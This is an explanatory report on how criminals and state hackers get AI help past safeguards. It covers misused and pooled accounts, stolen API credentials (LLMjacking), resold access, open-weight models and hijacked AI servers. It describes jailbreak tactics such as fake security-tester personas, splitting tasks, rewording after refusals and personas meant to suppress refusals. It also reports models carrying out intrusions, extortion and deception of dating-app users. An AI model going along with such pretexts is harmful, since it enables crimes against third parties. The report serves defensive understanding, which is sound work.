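# How attackers obtain AI capability without safeguards: misused accounts, stolen credentials, open-weight models and criminal tools

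## Where a model's safeguards sit and what it means to remove them

Companies that build large AI models use safeguards to try to limit the harm people can do with them. They train the models to decline some requests, screen the traffic, watch customers' accounts and choose whom to serve. Criminals and state-backed hackers want the models' help with fewer safeguards, and they have five main ways to get it: opening accounts and misusing them, stealing other people's access, buying use from a reseller, running a downloadable model on their own machines, or paying for a criminal product with a model inside it. These routes avoid different safeguards. A thief with a company's password still faces a model trained to decline some requests, whereas someone running a downloaded model no longer deals with its maker.

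Most public evidence comes from AI providers and security firms, which often have products to sell and see mainly what crosses their own systems. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including Russian espionage, and extortion by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang. No provider can see as much of what people do with a model on a private machine.

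### Weights, credentials and tokens

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training determines the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model and alter it.

A hosted model's weights stay on computers that belong to the provider or a cloud company. Users reach the model over the internet through a chat application or an API, the interface that lets a customer's own software send requests and get answers back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. The categories can overlap, since a company may host a model whose weights are also public. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer scale, from models that no outsider can use to models released with their weights,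 training data and code. For misuse, the most important distinction is whether someone sends requests to another party's computer or has a copy of the weights. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, which is one reason to steal access to a hosted model even though free models exist.

A hosted service uses a credential to identify who is making a request and whom to bill. The credential may be a password, an API key that a program sends with its requests, or a session token that keeps a user logged in. The service checks the credential rather than the person, so at that moment it can't distinguish the customer from someone else who presents the customer's credential.

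"Token" on its own means the unit in which providers bill, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. According to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic charged API customers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for its model Claude Fable 5. A request with 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would cost 30 cents. But software that lets a model work through a long task by itself can make thousands of such requests. If the credential is stolen, its owner may have to pay for every successful one, as Business Standard (2026) pointed out in its coverage of one break-in.

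### Four layers

There is no agreed way to classify safeguards. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) divides them into three layers: training, interventions during use, such as filters, and monitoring afterwards. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists five types, including control over who gets access. Grouping safeguards into four types by where they sit is more useful here because it shows what an attacker must obtain, or get away from, before each one stops working.

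The innermost layer is refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large amount of general text and train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings that people or other models give to its output. This training changes the model's weights, so any copy of the weights includes the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum describes current methods as changing surface behaviour while leaving the underlying capability in place. A jailbreak exploits this with wording that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, for example by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Bengio and colleagues cite one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A person who holds the weights can instead remove the refusals through further training.

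Some developers also keep dangerous material out of the training data. This safeguard is in the weights too, but removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never had. However, the Forum notes that a user can still supply the missing knowledge in the request or through further training.

The second layer consists of filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and can block either. Many are themselves language models, trained to recognise forbidden content. Others, called probes, detect patterns in the model's internal calculations, which takes much less computing. Filters normally run on the provider's side and act on all traffic, whoever sent it. Anthropic's 2026 releases show that this layer can be separated from the weights. Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. But Fable 5, the version on general sale, had filters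 that flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects, while Mythos 5 went at first only to selected partners. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a comically broad range of biological questions were passed to an older model, Opus 4.8. The Frontier Model Forum warns that language-model filters can also miss a malicious request when the sender splits it into innocent steps or spreads it over several accounts.

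The third layer consists of account checks, monitoring and bans. A provider may ask for a phone number or proof of identity at the start, then look for suspicious patterns over days or weeks and suspend the account if it finds them. This monitoring requires records, and thezvi reports that customers had to accept 30 days' data retention to use Fable 5. The Forum's report describes responses that increase with severity, from blocking an answer or closing a session to human review and, in extreme cases, a report to the police.

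All the safeguards in this layer depend on tying requests to a person, which is harder with API use because the paying customer is often a company with users of its own. Anthropic suggests that such customers give each user an ID but lets them decide whether to pass the IDs on. If they don't, the provider may see only one key for many users. Attackers deliberately create the same problem. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes China-linked hackers who tried to automate the registration of premium accounts, and others who used software that pools many accounts behind one connection. Google's analysts write that such pooling can hide individual patterns of use from safety monitoring.

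The outermost layer is the provider's decision about whom to serve, with which version, and whether to publish the weights. A provider can loosen the other layers for people it trusts. The Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who get a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens so that they can work on vaccines. Of these decisions, only publication cannot be reversed. Download sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models by the security company 10a Labs, found that repackaged copies stay available under other accounts and on other sites. By publishing the weights, the provider also gives up the second and third layers for everyone who runs the model privately.

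### What "without safeguards" means

An attacker has capability without a given safeguard when two conditions hold. The model does the harmful work the attacker asks for, and the safeguard does not act on the request, the person or the copy of the model in use. The attacker may have bypassed the safeguard, or it may never have been there. A stolen key to a model that refuses everything the thief wants does not meet the first condition. The second condition has to be judged separately for each layer of safeguards. An unqualified "without safeguards" should mean that none of the four layers is acting, and many cases described that way fall well short of this standard.

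Used loosely, the phrase can mean a model that does not refuse, a user whom the provider cannot identify, or use that nobody monitors. Any of these can occur without the others. The vaccine researcher has a model that seldom refuses, but the provider knows the researcher's name and may be logging every request. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers took AI API keys from a victim's software suppliers, and Anthropic says they used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The key linked their requests to the wrong person, but stealing it did not change the model's refusals or the filters. An ordinary open-weight model on a home computer also still refuses, though nobody monitors its use.

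Attackers who run an open-weight model themselves escape monitoring to varying degrees. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that suspected China-linked spies ran an open-weight model inside cloud systems they had already broken into. No AI provider could read those requests, but the victim or the cloud company might still have noticed the computing activity.

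### What each route takes away

In the table below, "removed" means that a layer does not constrain the attacker, "weakened" means that it still works but with worse information or less effect, and "intact" means that it works as it would for any customer. The entries are inferred from where each layer sits and describe the typical case. An access reseller sells use of a model obtained through stolen, pooled or falsely registered accounts. A modified model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. A criminal AI tool may be built on a modified model, or it may be a wrapper, a product sold under its own name that passes buyers' requests to someone else's model.

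| Route | Refusal training | Filters | Account checks, monitoring, bans | Decision whom to serve and what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused account | Intact | Intact | Weakened: details may be false and a banned user can return | Weakened: an excluded person may get in under another name |
| Stolen credential | Intact | Intact | Weakened: identity and history are the victim's | Removed: the provider accepted the victim, not the thief |
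| Resold access | Intact | Weakened if requests are spread over accounts | Weakened: many buyers share accounts | Removed: the reseller picks the customers |
| Open-weight model on one's own machine | Intact as published; removed in a modified model | Removed | Removed | Removed: publication is irreversible |
| Criminal AI tool | Wrapper: intact. Modified model: removed | Wrapper: as for resold access. Modified model: removed | Wrapper: weakened. Modified model: removed | Removed: the seller picks the customers |

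A safeguard that is "intact" can still fail. A jailbreaker leaves the model's refusal training in place but finds wording that gets past it. A "weakened" safeguard can also still be useful. Google detected campaigns to copy its models' behaviour, some using more than 100 million prompts, even though the attackers hid behind proxies, compromised credentials and fraudulent accounts, according to IT Brief Australia.

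Every route through a hosted model leaves the model's refusals in place, while running a model privately removes all the safeguards outside the weights. An attacker who wants the strongest models without refusals therefore has to combine methods, typically some form of access and a jailbreak. Another way would be to steal the weights of a leading hosted model. The stolen copy would still refuse at first, but the thief could remove its refusals by further training. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft.

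### The same request sent three ways

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and also hosts the model with filters and monitoring. Someone asks the hosted model for help breaking into a particular firm's network, once from an account in their own name and once from a stolen account. They also send the same request to a modified copy they run at home.

All four layers apply when someone sends a harmful request from an account in their real name. The model will probably refuse. If the wording gets past the refusal, a filter may stop the answer. If the filter misses it too, monitoring can still find the request later in the logs, and the provider can close the account and report the sender.

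The same request sent from a stolen account reaches the same weights, so the refusal training works exactly as before. The filter does too, with one possible exception. Some detection systems also consider past use, so a victim's clean history could make the request look less suspicious. The main difference comes after the request, when a ban falls on the victim and the thief loses only a key. Monitoring may detect the theft through an unexpected location or an odd pattern of requests, but the provider's choice of customers does not restrict a thief it never chose. If the model refuses, the thief gains nothing from that request and has not obtained capability without safeguards. If it complies, the thief gets the same answer the honest account would have got, with much less risk of being held responsible.

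A modified model run at home has none of the four layers of safeguards, which are lost for different reasons. 10a Labs stresses that the modification targets the refusals trained into the weights, not external filters. The filters and monitoring run on the company's computers, so downloading the model leaves them behind, and the company gave up its choice of users when it published the model. An unmodified copy at home would still have the refusals, and a modified copy on a commercial host's computers could still be subject to that host's filters and account rules.

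If the company learns that the wording works, it can correct the hosted model for every user at once, including the users of both the honest and the stolen account. But it cannot make anyone update a copy at home.

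## Misuse of commercial AI services through accounts the attacker opened

The simplest way to get a hosted model's help with a crime is to open an account with the provider. The attacker signs up under a real or false name, then either hides the purpose of the work or asks openly and hopes the model agrees. Unlike theft, this route doesn't involve taking someone else's credentials or leaving them with the bill. The attacker can't alter the model, however, and still has to get past its refusals, the filters and the monitoring.

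Some attackers hide very little. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network in Cambodia whose workers occasionally told ChatGPT what they did, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Others disguise themselves only to gain access. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so propaganda officials there registered with foreign phone numbers and used VPNs, which conceal a user's location. Anthropic found that they repeatedly named their institutions and roles while using the service.

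### Lies about purpose

Attackers often claim a false professional role. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that APT31, a China-based hacking group, had invented a scenario and an expert persona to get Google's Gemini model to plan security tests against specific US targets. In May GTIG described a group it calls UNC2814 using similar personas to look for flaws in the software of routers and other devices. The pretext is hard to detect because companies do hire security testers who make the same requests, and a model usually has no way to check whether the target has hired the user.

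Attackers also divide a harmful job into parts that each look harmless. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who was building spyware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into ordinary-looking web development and spread it over later, smaller sessions, since a fake login page is mostly a normal web page.

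Some users try again after a refusal. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude declined to produce a report for Chinese domestic security work. The user reworded the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

Sometimes a customer does not need to lie to the model because the request does not reveal its purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group found malware that requested pieces of code from Gemini, and judged that the request would probably not look malicious to anyone who did not know where it came from. A Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as thousands of people on fake dating apps. Anthropic says the studio's instructions read like instructions for an ordinary companion chatbot and gave no sign of the payments or deception, and that Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange the company sampled.

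### The cases providers have reported

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal also used Claude to help decide which data to take and how to word the threats.

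In the espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, the model worked more independently. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the attackers connected Claude Code to hacking tools it could run itself. Claude got into a victim's cloud systems through a weakness in a public web server, collected credentials and used them to go further, deciding what to probe next without waiting for instructions. People chose the goals and directed the final download. The attackers falsely told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. They compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them.

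Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used the model to develop tools, mainly malware, and only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a network they had entered. But the share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. These figures cover only accounts that Anthropic banned, so they may not represent all attackers.

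Anthropic picked accounts it knew enough about to classify and designed the score itself. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The table shows some of the larger cases from the 2026 reports.

| Case | Targets | What the model did | What it refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage (Anthropic, September) | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Ran phishing operations, sorted stolen data, rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it | No refusals reported |
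| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, including two undergraduates (Anthropic, September) | About 50 organisations, including government agencies | Searched security products for unknown flaws, scouted networks, helped with break-ins | No refusals reported |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen (Anthropic, September) | None named | Wrote guidance software for a rocket | Safeguards blocked many requests, but not all |
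| User linked to Chinese law enforcement (OpenAI, February) | Japan's prime minister, Chinese dissidents | Edited progress reports on covert operations | Planning the operation against the prime minister |
| Romance scam in Cambodia (OpenAI, February) | Indonesian men | Wrote advertisements, translated messages, powered a chatbot that posed as a receptionist | No refusals reported |
| China-based hacking group UNC795 (Google, February) | None named | Fixed code and did research, several days a week | Creating capabilities that broke Google's policies |

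After the refusals, UNC795 kept using Gemini for other work but did not get the prohibited capabilities from it. The Chinese law enforcement user's later progress reports suggested that the operation against the prime minister had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

Several later OpenAI reports concern propaganda and fraud. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, covers two groups of accounts, probably Chinese. One group produced comments blaming AI data centres for higher household electricity prices. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, from August 2026, describes accounts that promoted a supposedly Israel-based institute while disguising their Russian origin. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and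 Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. They also hired people in Latin America to do genuine research for a front organisation, apparently without telling them who was behind it.

Google's assessment has become more serious over the year. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen state-backed hackers achieve breakthrough capabilities with AI. By September, the group was reporting that criminals and states increasingly used AI to automate and scale their attacks (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). It titled its November update *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

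Providers seldom state how long misuse lasted before they noticed, but some cases allow a rough estimate. Russian developers began using Claude for an attack-drone project in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had stopped them by the end of August, so they had at most three and a half months. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The dating-app studio's personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April. But Anthropic banned a commercial surveillance project while it was still a pilot. A filter also blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more dangerous, and the block led to an investigation the same month.

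### False and pooled accounts

An attacker who expects a ban can prepare by having more than one account. Google's May 2026 report describes two China-linked groups that did this in different ways. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one of them, UNC6201, try to use a publicly available program that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The program supposedly handles the whole process, including CAPTCHAs and text-message verification. A group that can open accounts automatically can move from one free trial to the next, using the premium service without paying and losing little when the provider closes an account.

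UNC5673, which has targeted governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Members can share the cost, and if one account is lost, the others still work. Each provider sees only the part of the work that reaches its own model. Google does not say how many accounts either group obtained, and it says only that UNC6201 attempted to use the registration program.

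The number of accounts varies widely in Anthropic's cases. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Two linked Iranian surveillance units had 16 accounts between them, and the Iranian spyware developer used free accounts under 16 separate one-person organisations. The largest pools belonged to companies that wanted to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one pool and had a second pool ready. Some people run such pools as a business and sell access.

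### Whether bans work

Banning an account stops an attacker only if the provider recognises the misuse, can link the account to whoever is behind it, and can make it hard for them to get another. The evidence that providers meet these conditions is uneven.

Providers recognise some misuse and have published dozens of cases. Filters work well on subjects they were built to block. The bird-flu researcher, for instance, could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models. Providers are worse at recognising misuse when the same request could serve a good or a bad purpose. Claude refused the Iranian surveillance units' explicit requests to profile people, but the safeguards let through many requests for software to do the profiling. Providers also benefit from outside help, as when a tip from investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in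 the Central African Republic. Nobody can calculate the share of misuse that providers catch, because the cases they miss do not appear in their reports.

Connecting accounts to people takes more work, and pooled accounts are harder to trace, but investigators often manage it. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to one Claude account and a French advertising agency. It also linked nine accounts to the Russian drone developers, even though eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Tips from other companies can help. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who kept returning to ChatGPT after being removed, which led to a Kenyan propaganda account on Claude.

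The weakest assumption is that new accounts are hard to open. After Anthropic banned the operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application and worked with partners to take down its relay networks, the operator returned within days and was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported the return of a probably Russian influence operation. Some attackers design their software so that they can replace lost access. Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed Android malware whose operators could change its Gemini keys remotely, without reinstalling it.

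Providers have responded by trying to recognise the attacker as well as the account. Anthropic expected the Bangladeshi operator to come back, so it built detection around his way of working. A returning user can change name and phone number in minutes, but may find it harder to change a whole production process. When OpenAI acted against a scam campaign in the Cambodian city of Poipet, it banned accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Providers can also demand proof of identity from users they suspect. These measures should make it harder for attackers to return, though the published cases don't show how much harder.

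A ban also can't undo what the model has already produced. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the system, which runs on local computers with a local model. The Yemeni engineers had likewise built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. Bans should disrupt an operation most when it needs the model every day. The dating-app studio, which sent about 2.4 million messages through Claude in two weeks, would have had to find another model at once or stop talking to its victims.

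Attackers can often switch to another model. The operator of the chikungunya platform changed it to send biology questions to models with looser safeguards. Employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable 5 and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, both of which they thought had weaker safeguards. On this evidence, bans interrupt misuse and sometimes stop an operation early, but they do not reliably keep a determined group away from capable models.

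### What the records are worth

Defenders of hosted models can reply that even when a ban fails to keep someone out, the provider still has a useful record of what they did. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how investigators review suspicious activity, identify the people behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and share what they learned with governments and other companies. Without the stored conversations, most of the cases above would probably have stayed unknown.

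Providers can also use the records to learn about users' activities beyond the misuse of a model. The Chinese law enforcement user asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on an effort to silence critics, which apparently involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's investigators then found online activity that matched some of the tactics in the reports. Anthropic learned from its logs that a member of the Changsha group was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company.

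A record of what a user typed does not prove that what they described happened. The Cambodian scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Similarly, Anthropic cannot see where propaganda goes after it leaves Claude, so it has to look for it on social media.

Some customers also avoid leaving a record with the AI provider. The chikungunya platform sent its users' requests through a service that kept no data, which hid their content from Anthropic. The Chinese progress reports mentioned AI models that the operators ran on their own computers. OpenAI knows about those models only because someone used ChatGPT to edit the reports.

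## Stolen credentials and hijacked computers

Instead of opening their own accounts, attackers can use stolen credentials or hijacked computers to run AI models at the victim's expense. Security companies call this LLMjacking. The name combines "LLM" (large language model) with "cryptojacking", the older crime of secretly using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Unlike a hijacked processor, which runs whatever the attacker gives it, a hijacked model may refuse the attacker's requests.

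### From a calculated cost to real bills

The cloud security company Sysdig published the first report on LLMjacking in May 2024. Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* explains that attackers had stolen cloud credentials through a known flaw in outdated web software and then tried to use Claude models in the victim's cloud account. They also had a script that tested credentials against ten AI services. Sysdig concluded that the attackers meant to sell the access to other criminals.

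Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. This figure is a calculated worst case, not an actual bill, and it assumes that the attacker runs a Claude 2 model in several regions at once, at the highest rate the cloud company allows. Sysdig added that an attacker who used up the whole allowance would also lock out the victim.

*LLMjacking*, a history written for Sysdig (Morin, 2026), describes how the attackers adapted. They added the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to their targets within days of its release. At first they used models already available in the victim's account, but later they tried to switch on others. This put many more companies at risk, because even a company that has never used AI may have a cloud account that attackers could use to run models.

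Cloud companies often make customers request access to a model before they can use it. Sysdig's researcher called this step "more of a speed bump" in 2024, and a later case supports that view. In May 2026 an attacker with a stolen cloud identity found that the victim's account was blocked from using AI models. Business Standard, drawing on a case study by the security company CrowdStrike, reported that the attacker obtained broader permissions, completed the access requirements and then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

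The highest reported costs come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for clients. As quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), it reports charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the attackers' access. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

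*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) gives more detail from the same report. In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second on average. At 30 cents a call, the price of the fairly long request in the earlier example, the bill would have been more than $150,000. Several victims had never activated the AI services that the attackers used. One attacker kept checking the cloud company's billing page to see the victim's charges.

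These figures measure different things, so they do not show that the daily cost has doubled since 2024. Sysdig calculated a maximum for one model that is now old, while Google reported some of the largest charges its investigators had found. Companies are more likely to call in Mandiant after a large loss than a small one, so $1 million is probably far above the typical cost. A cloud company may also waive some of the charges. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but it quotes Google as saying only that one group "quickly" ran up more than $100,000. Sysdig's figure was an estimate, and the November report adds evidence that companies have really been charged such amounts.

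### Where the credentials come from

Many credentials leak by accident. Programmers sometimes publish code that contains a key, and Sugue reports that attackers took valid credentials from public repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Attackers can also use a credential that wasn't issued for an AI service, such as a GitHub token or a general cloud credential, if it lets them into an account where AI services are available.

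A second source is password-stealing malware, which criminals have long used to copy logins saved in web browsers. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some of this malware now also searches for the settings files of AI coding assistants. These files may contain API keys in plain text. A thief who infects a programmer's laptop can therefore gain access to an employer's AI account even if the programmer never saved a password in the browser.

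Attackers can also tamper with software that other people install. In March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, compromised LiteLLM, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway, a program that connects a company's software to the AI services it pays for. The gateway needs credentials for every service it connects to, so one compromised installation could expose keys to several providers. SiliconANGLE does not report how many keys the group obtained this way or whether anyone used them to run models.

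TeamPCP then compromised other packages on several of the main sites where programmers download software. It hid some of its malware in folders that belong to AI coding assistants, where a programmer might mistake it for routine files. Some samples also contained text that was probably meant to trigger the refusal training of AI-based security scanners, so that the scanners would refuse to examine the malware and it would be more likely to get through.

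Attackers who have broken into a company can collect credentials from inside it, and AI has made this faster. SiliconANGLE describes a suspected criminal who entered an organisation's cloud systems and set up several AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in less than six hours and handled technical problems without a human operator. Google does not appear to have said how many of these credentials gave access to AI services, so the case is better evidence of how fast credentials can be stolen than of LLMjacking.

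### What theft removes

A stolen credential hides the attacker behind the identity of a real customer who has already passed the provider's checks. An attacker who opens an account under a false name gets some of the same protection, but has to invent a customer who can pass those checks.

The thief also doesn't pay for access. Price limits how much harmful work people can afford to attempt, although it is not a safeguard in the sense used here. Sysdig's researcher noted that high prices normally encourage programmers to use a model efficiently, and that attackers with stolen access have no such incentive. They can let an agent run for thousands of steps on a task that will probably fail, or keep rewording a request that the model has refused.

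Thieves also have little to fear from a ban, because they lose only a stolen key. Some try to prepare for that loss. TechRadar reports that a group Google calls UNC6993 used stolen keys to try to create more keys inside the victims' cloud projects. If this works, the attacker might still have access after the victim cancels the original key.

Theft adds one obstacle, however, because the victim has a financial reason to notice. Attackers who use as much as they can, usually to resell it, cause a spike in the bill that the finance department may question. An attacker who wants anonymous help with a single break-in may add only a few dollars to a large company's monthly bill. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates described earlier used one stolen key for about three weeks while they attacked other organisations. The largest bills may therefore come from the thefts that are easiest to detect,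 and they are a poor guide to how much harm the stolen models helped to cause.

The model's refusals usually remain, because the thief has no access to the weights. But the thief gets the victim's permissions. If a provider has given a trusted customer a version with looser safeguards, such as the one for vaccine researchers described earlier, anyone who steals that customer's credential could use that version too. This makes such credentials more valuable to an attacker than those of ordinary customers.

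### The Storm-2139 case

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for using stolen customer credentials to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, through which the company sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group then altered what the services could do, getting around their safeguards, and resold the access along with detailed instructions for producing prohibited content. The results included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

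Microsoft's word "altered" probably refers to changes in how requests reached the models, or in settings that a customer controls. The group could not have retrained the models, because it had customers' credentials and not the weights. The credentials got it into the service, but it still had to get around the protections separately. This fits Microsoft's statement that the misuse "required deliberate efforts to bypass our safeguards".

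Microsoft divides the network into creators, who built the tools, providers, who supplied them, and end users, who made the images. Once the creators had found a method that worked, buyers could use it without knowing how to steal keys or get around filters. For these end users, the service behaved much like one without safeguards, although Microsoft's safeguards were still running.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of people whose names it did not yet know in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft publicly named some of the defendants. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* names four people and lists seven more as unidentified, and accuses them of a scheme to misuse its systems to produce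 illegal images. These are claims in a civil case, not criminal convictions.

It is unclear whether the case against the four named defendants has ended, or how. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's actions against cybercrime, describes Storm-2139 in the past tense, which suggests that Microsoft considers the operation over but is not evidence of a judgment against anyone. The early court orders showed that a company can act against such a group's infrastructure within weeks, before it has identified all the members.

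### Stealing computing power

A thief who steals access to a provider's model is still subject to the provider's safeguards, while one who steals computing power can choose which model to run on the victim's machines. The same break-in can provide both. In April 2026 an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's cloud account. Mitchell reports that the attacker switched on AI services there, started new machines and asked for a larger allowance of the specialised processors that run AI models.

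In the clearest example of stolen computing power, mentioned earlier, suspected China-linked spies ran an open-weight model inside cloud systems they had broken into. Google suspects a group it calls UNC6508, which has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America since 2023. The group sometimes stayed in their networks for more than a year before anyone noticed. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations in Google's September 2026 report, according to The National CIO Review's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*.

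UNC6508 could have rented machines or used a hosted model, so escaping AI providers' monitoring may have mattered more to the group than free computing power. As Ticong points out, research organisations already use a lot of computing power, so they may easily overlook an unauthorised model. Processing stolen documents on the hijacked computers would also let the group avoid sending them to an outside AI company, though Google has not publicly linked the model to that use.

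Neither Ticong nor SiliconANGLE names the model or says whether anyone had removed its refusals. An unmodified model would still decline some requests for hacking help, but it might readily translate or summarise stolen papers because those tasks are usually harmless. The group may therefore have gained secrecy and free computing without gaining a model that refuses less.

### Taking over AI servers

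Some attackers find a server where a model is already running, so they do not have to install anything. Companies and hobbyists who run open-weight models sometimes leave the server open to the internet without a password. Others expose a gateway like LiteLLM, which passes requests to commercial models that the owner pays for. In both cases, a stranger can send requests without stealing a credential.

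Symantec, a security company, studied these takeovers with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes what the decoy captured in the summer of 2026. The operators of an attack tool sent it their complete instructions, expecting a model to carry them out. The model was supposed to look for new targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners. It had about 74 tools and was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

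The operators meant the stolen model to direct the attack as well as answer questions about it. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent designed to carry out a full cyberattack without human intervention. But the decoy executed none of the instructions, so Symantec's evidence is about what the operators wanted and does not show that the tool could do it. Google wrote in September that it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets.

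Other decoys attracted similar users. Zenity's *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that three operators took over its exposed servers between March and May 2026. Two used them to run automated tools that test ways to break into systems, and the third connected a coding agent to help analyse websites. On 12 June, Sysdig saw another hacking tool use an exposed model for its reasoning.

These cases also provide the best evidence that hijacked models still refuse harmful requests. The operators in Symantec's case had added a jailbreak to get commercial models to cooperate, and the third operator in Zenity's had given the agent a persona designed to suppress refusals. They would have had little reason to do so if hijacked models obeyed every request. Decoys are built to record requests and may not answer as a real model would, so it is harder to tell from them how well the operators' wording worked.

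Using a stranger's server also carries a risk for the attacker, because the owner can read everything sent to it. In May 2026 Sysdig documented an AI agent that broke into an internal database, but Sysdig could see only the agent's actions because the model ran elsewhere. When the model runs on a hijacked server, the server's owner can also see the instructions. Few ordinary owners are likely to look, but security companies put some of these servers online to read what attackers send.

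### When the model and the machine have different owners

An attack can involve several victims, each of whom sees a different part of it. Suppose an attacker breaks into a university's cloud account and works from there to attack a hospital, with help from a hosted model accessed using a key stolen from a retailer. The AI provider can read the requests but thinks they come from the retailer. The retailer sees a higher bill, the university sees unexplained traffic, and the hospital sees the attack. Any of them might raise the alarm, but none can easily see the whole operation.

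The model's refusals and the provider's filters still work in this example. If the attacker instead ran an open-weight model on the university's machines, the provider and the retailer would no longer be involved. Only the university and its cloud company could notice the model, and neither normally reads what people type into programs on a rented machine.

The table shows how this differs between the main kinds of theft. The differences depend on where the model runs and who controls that computer.

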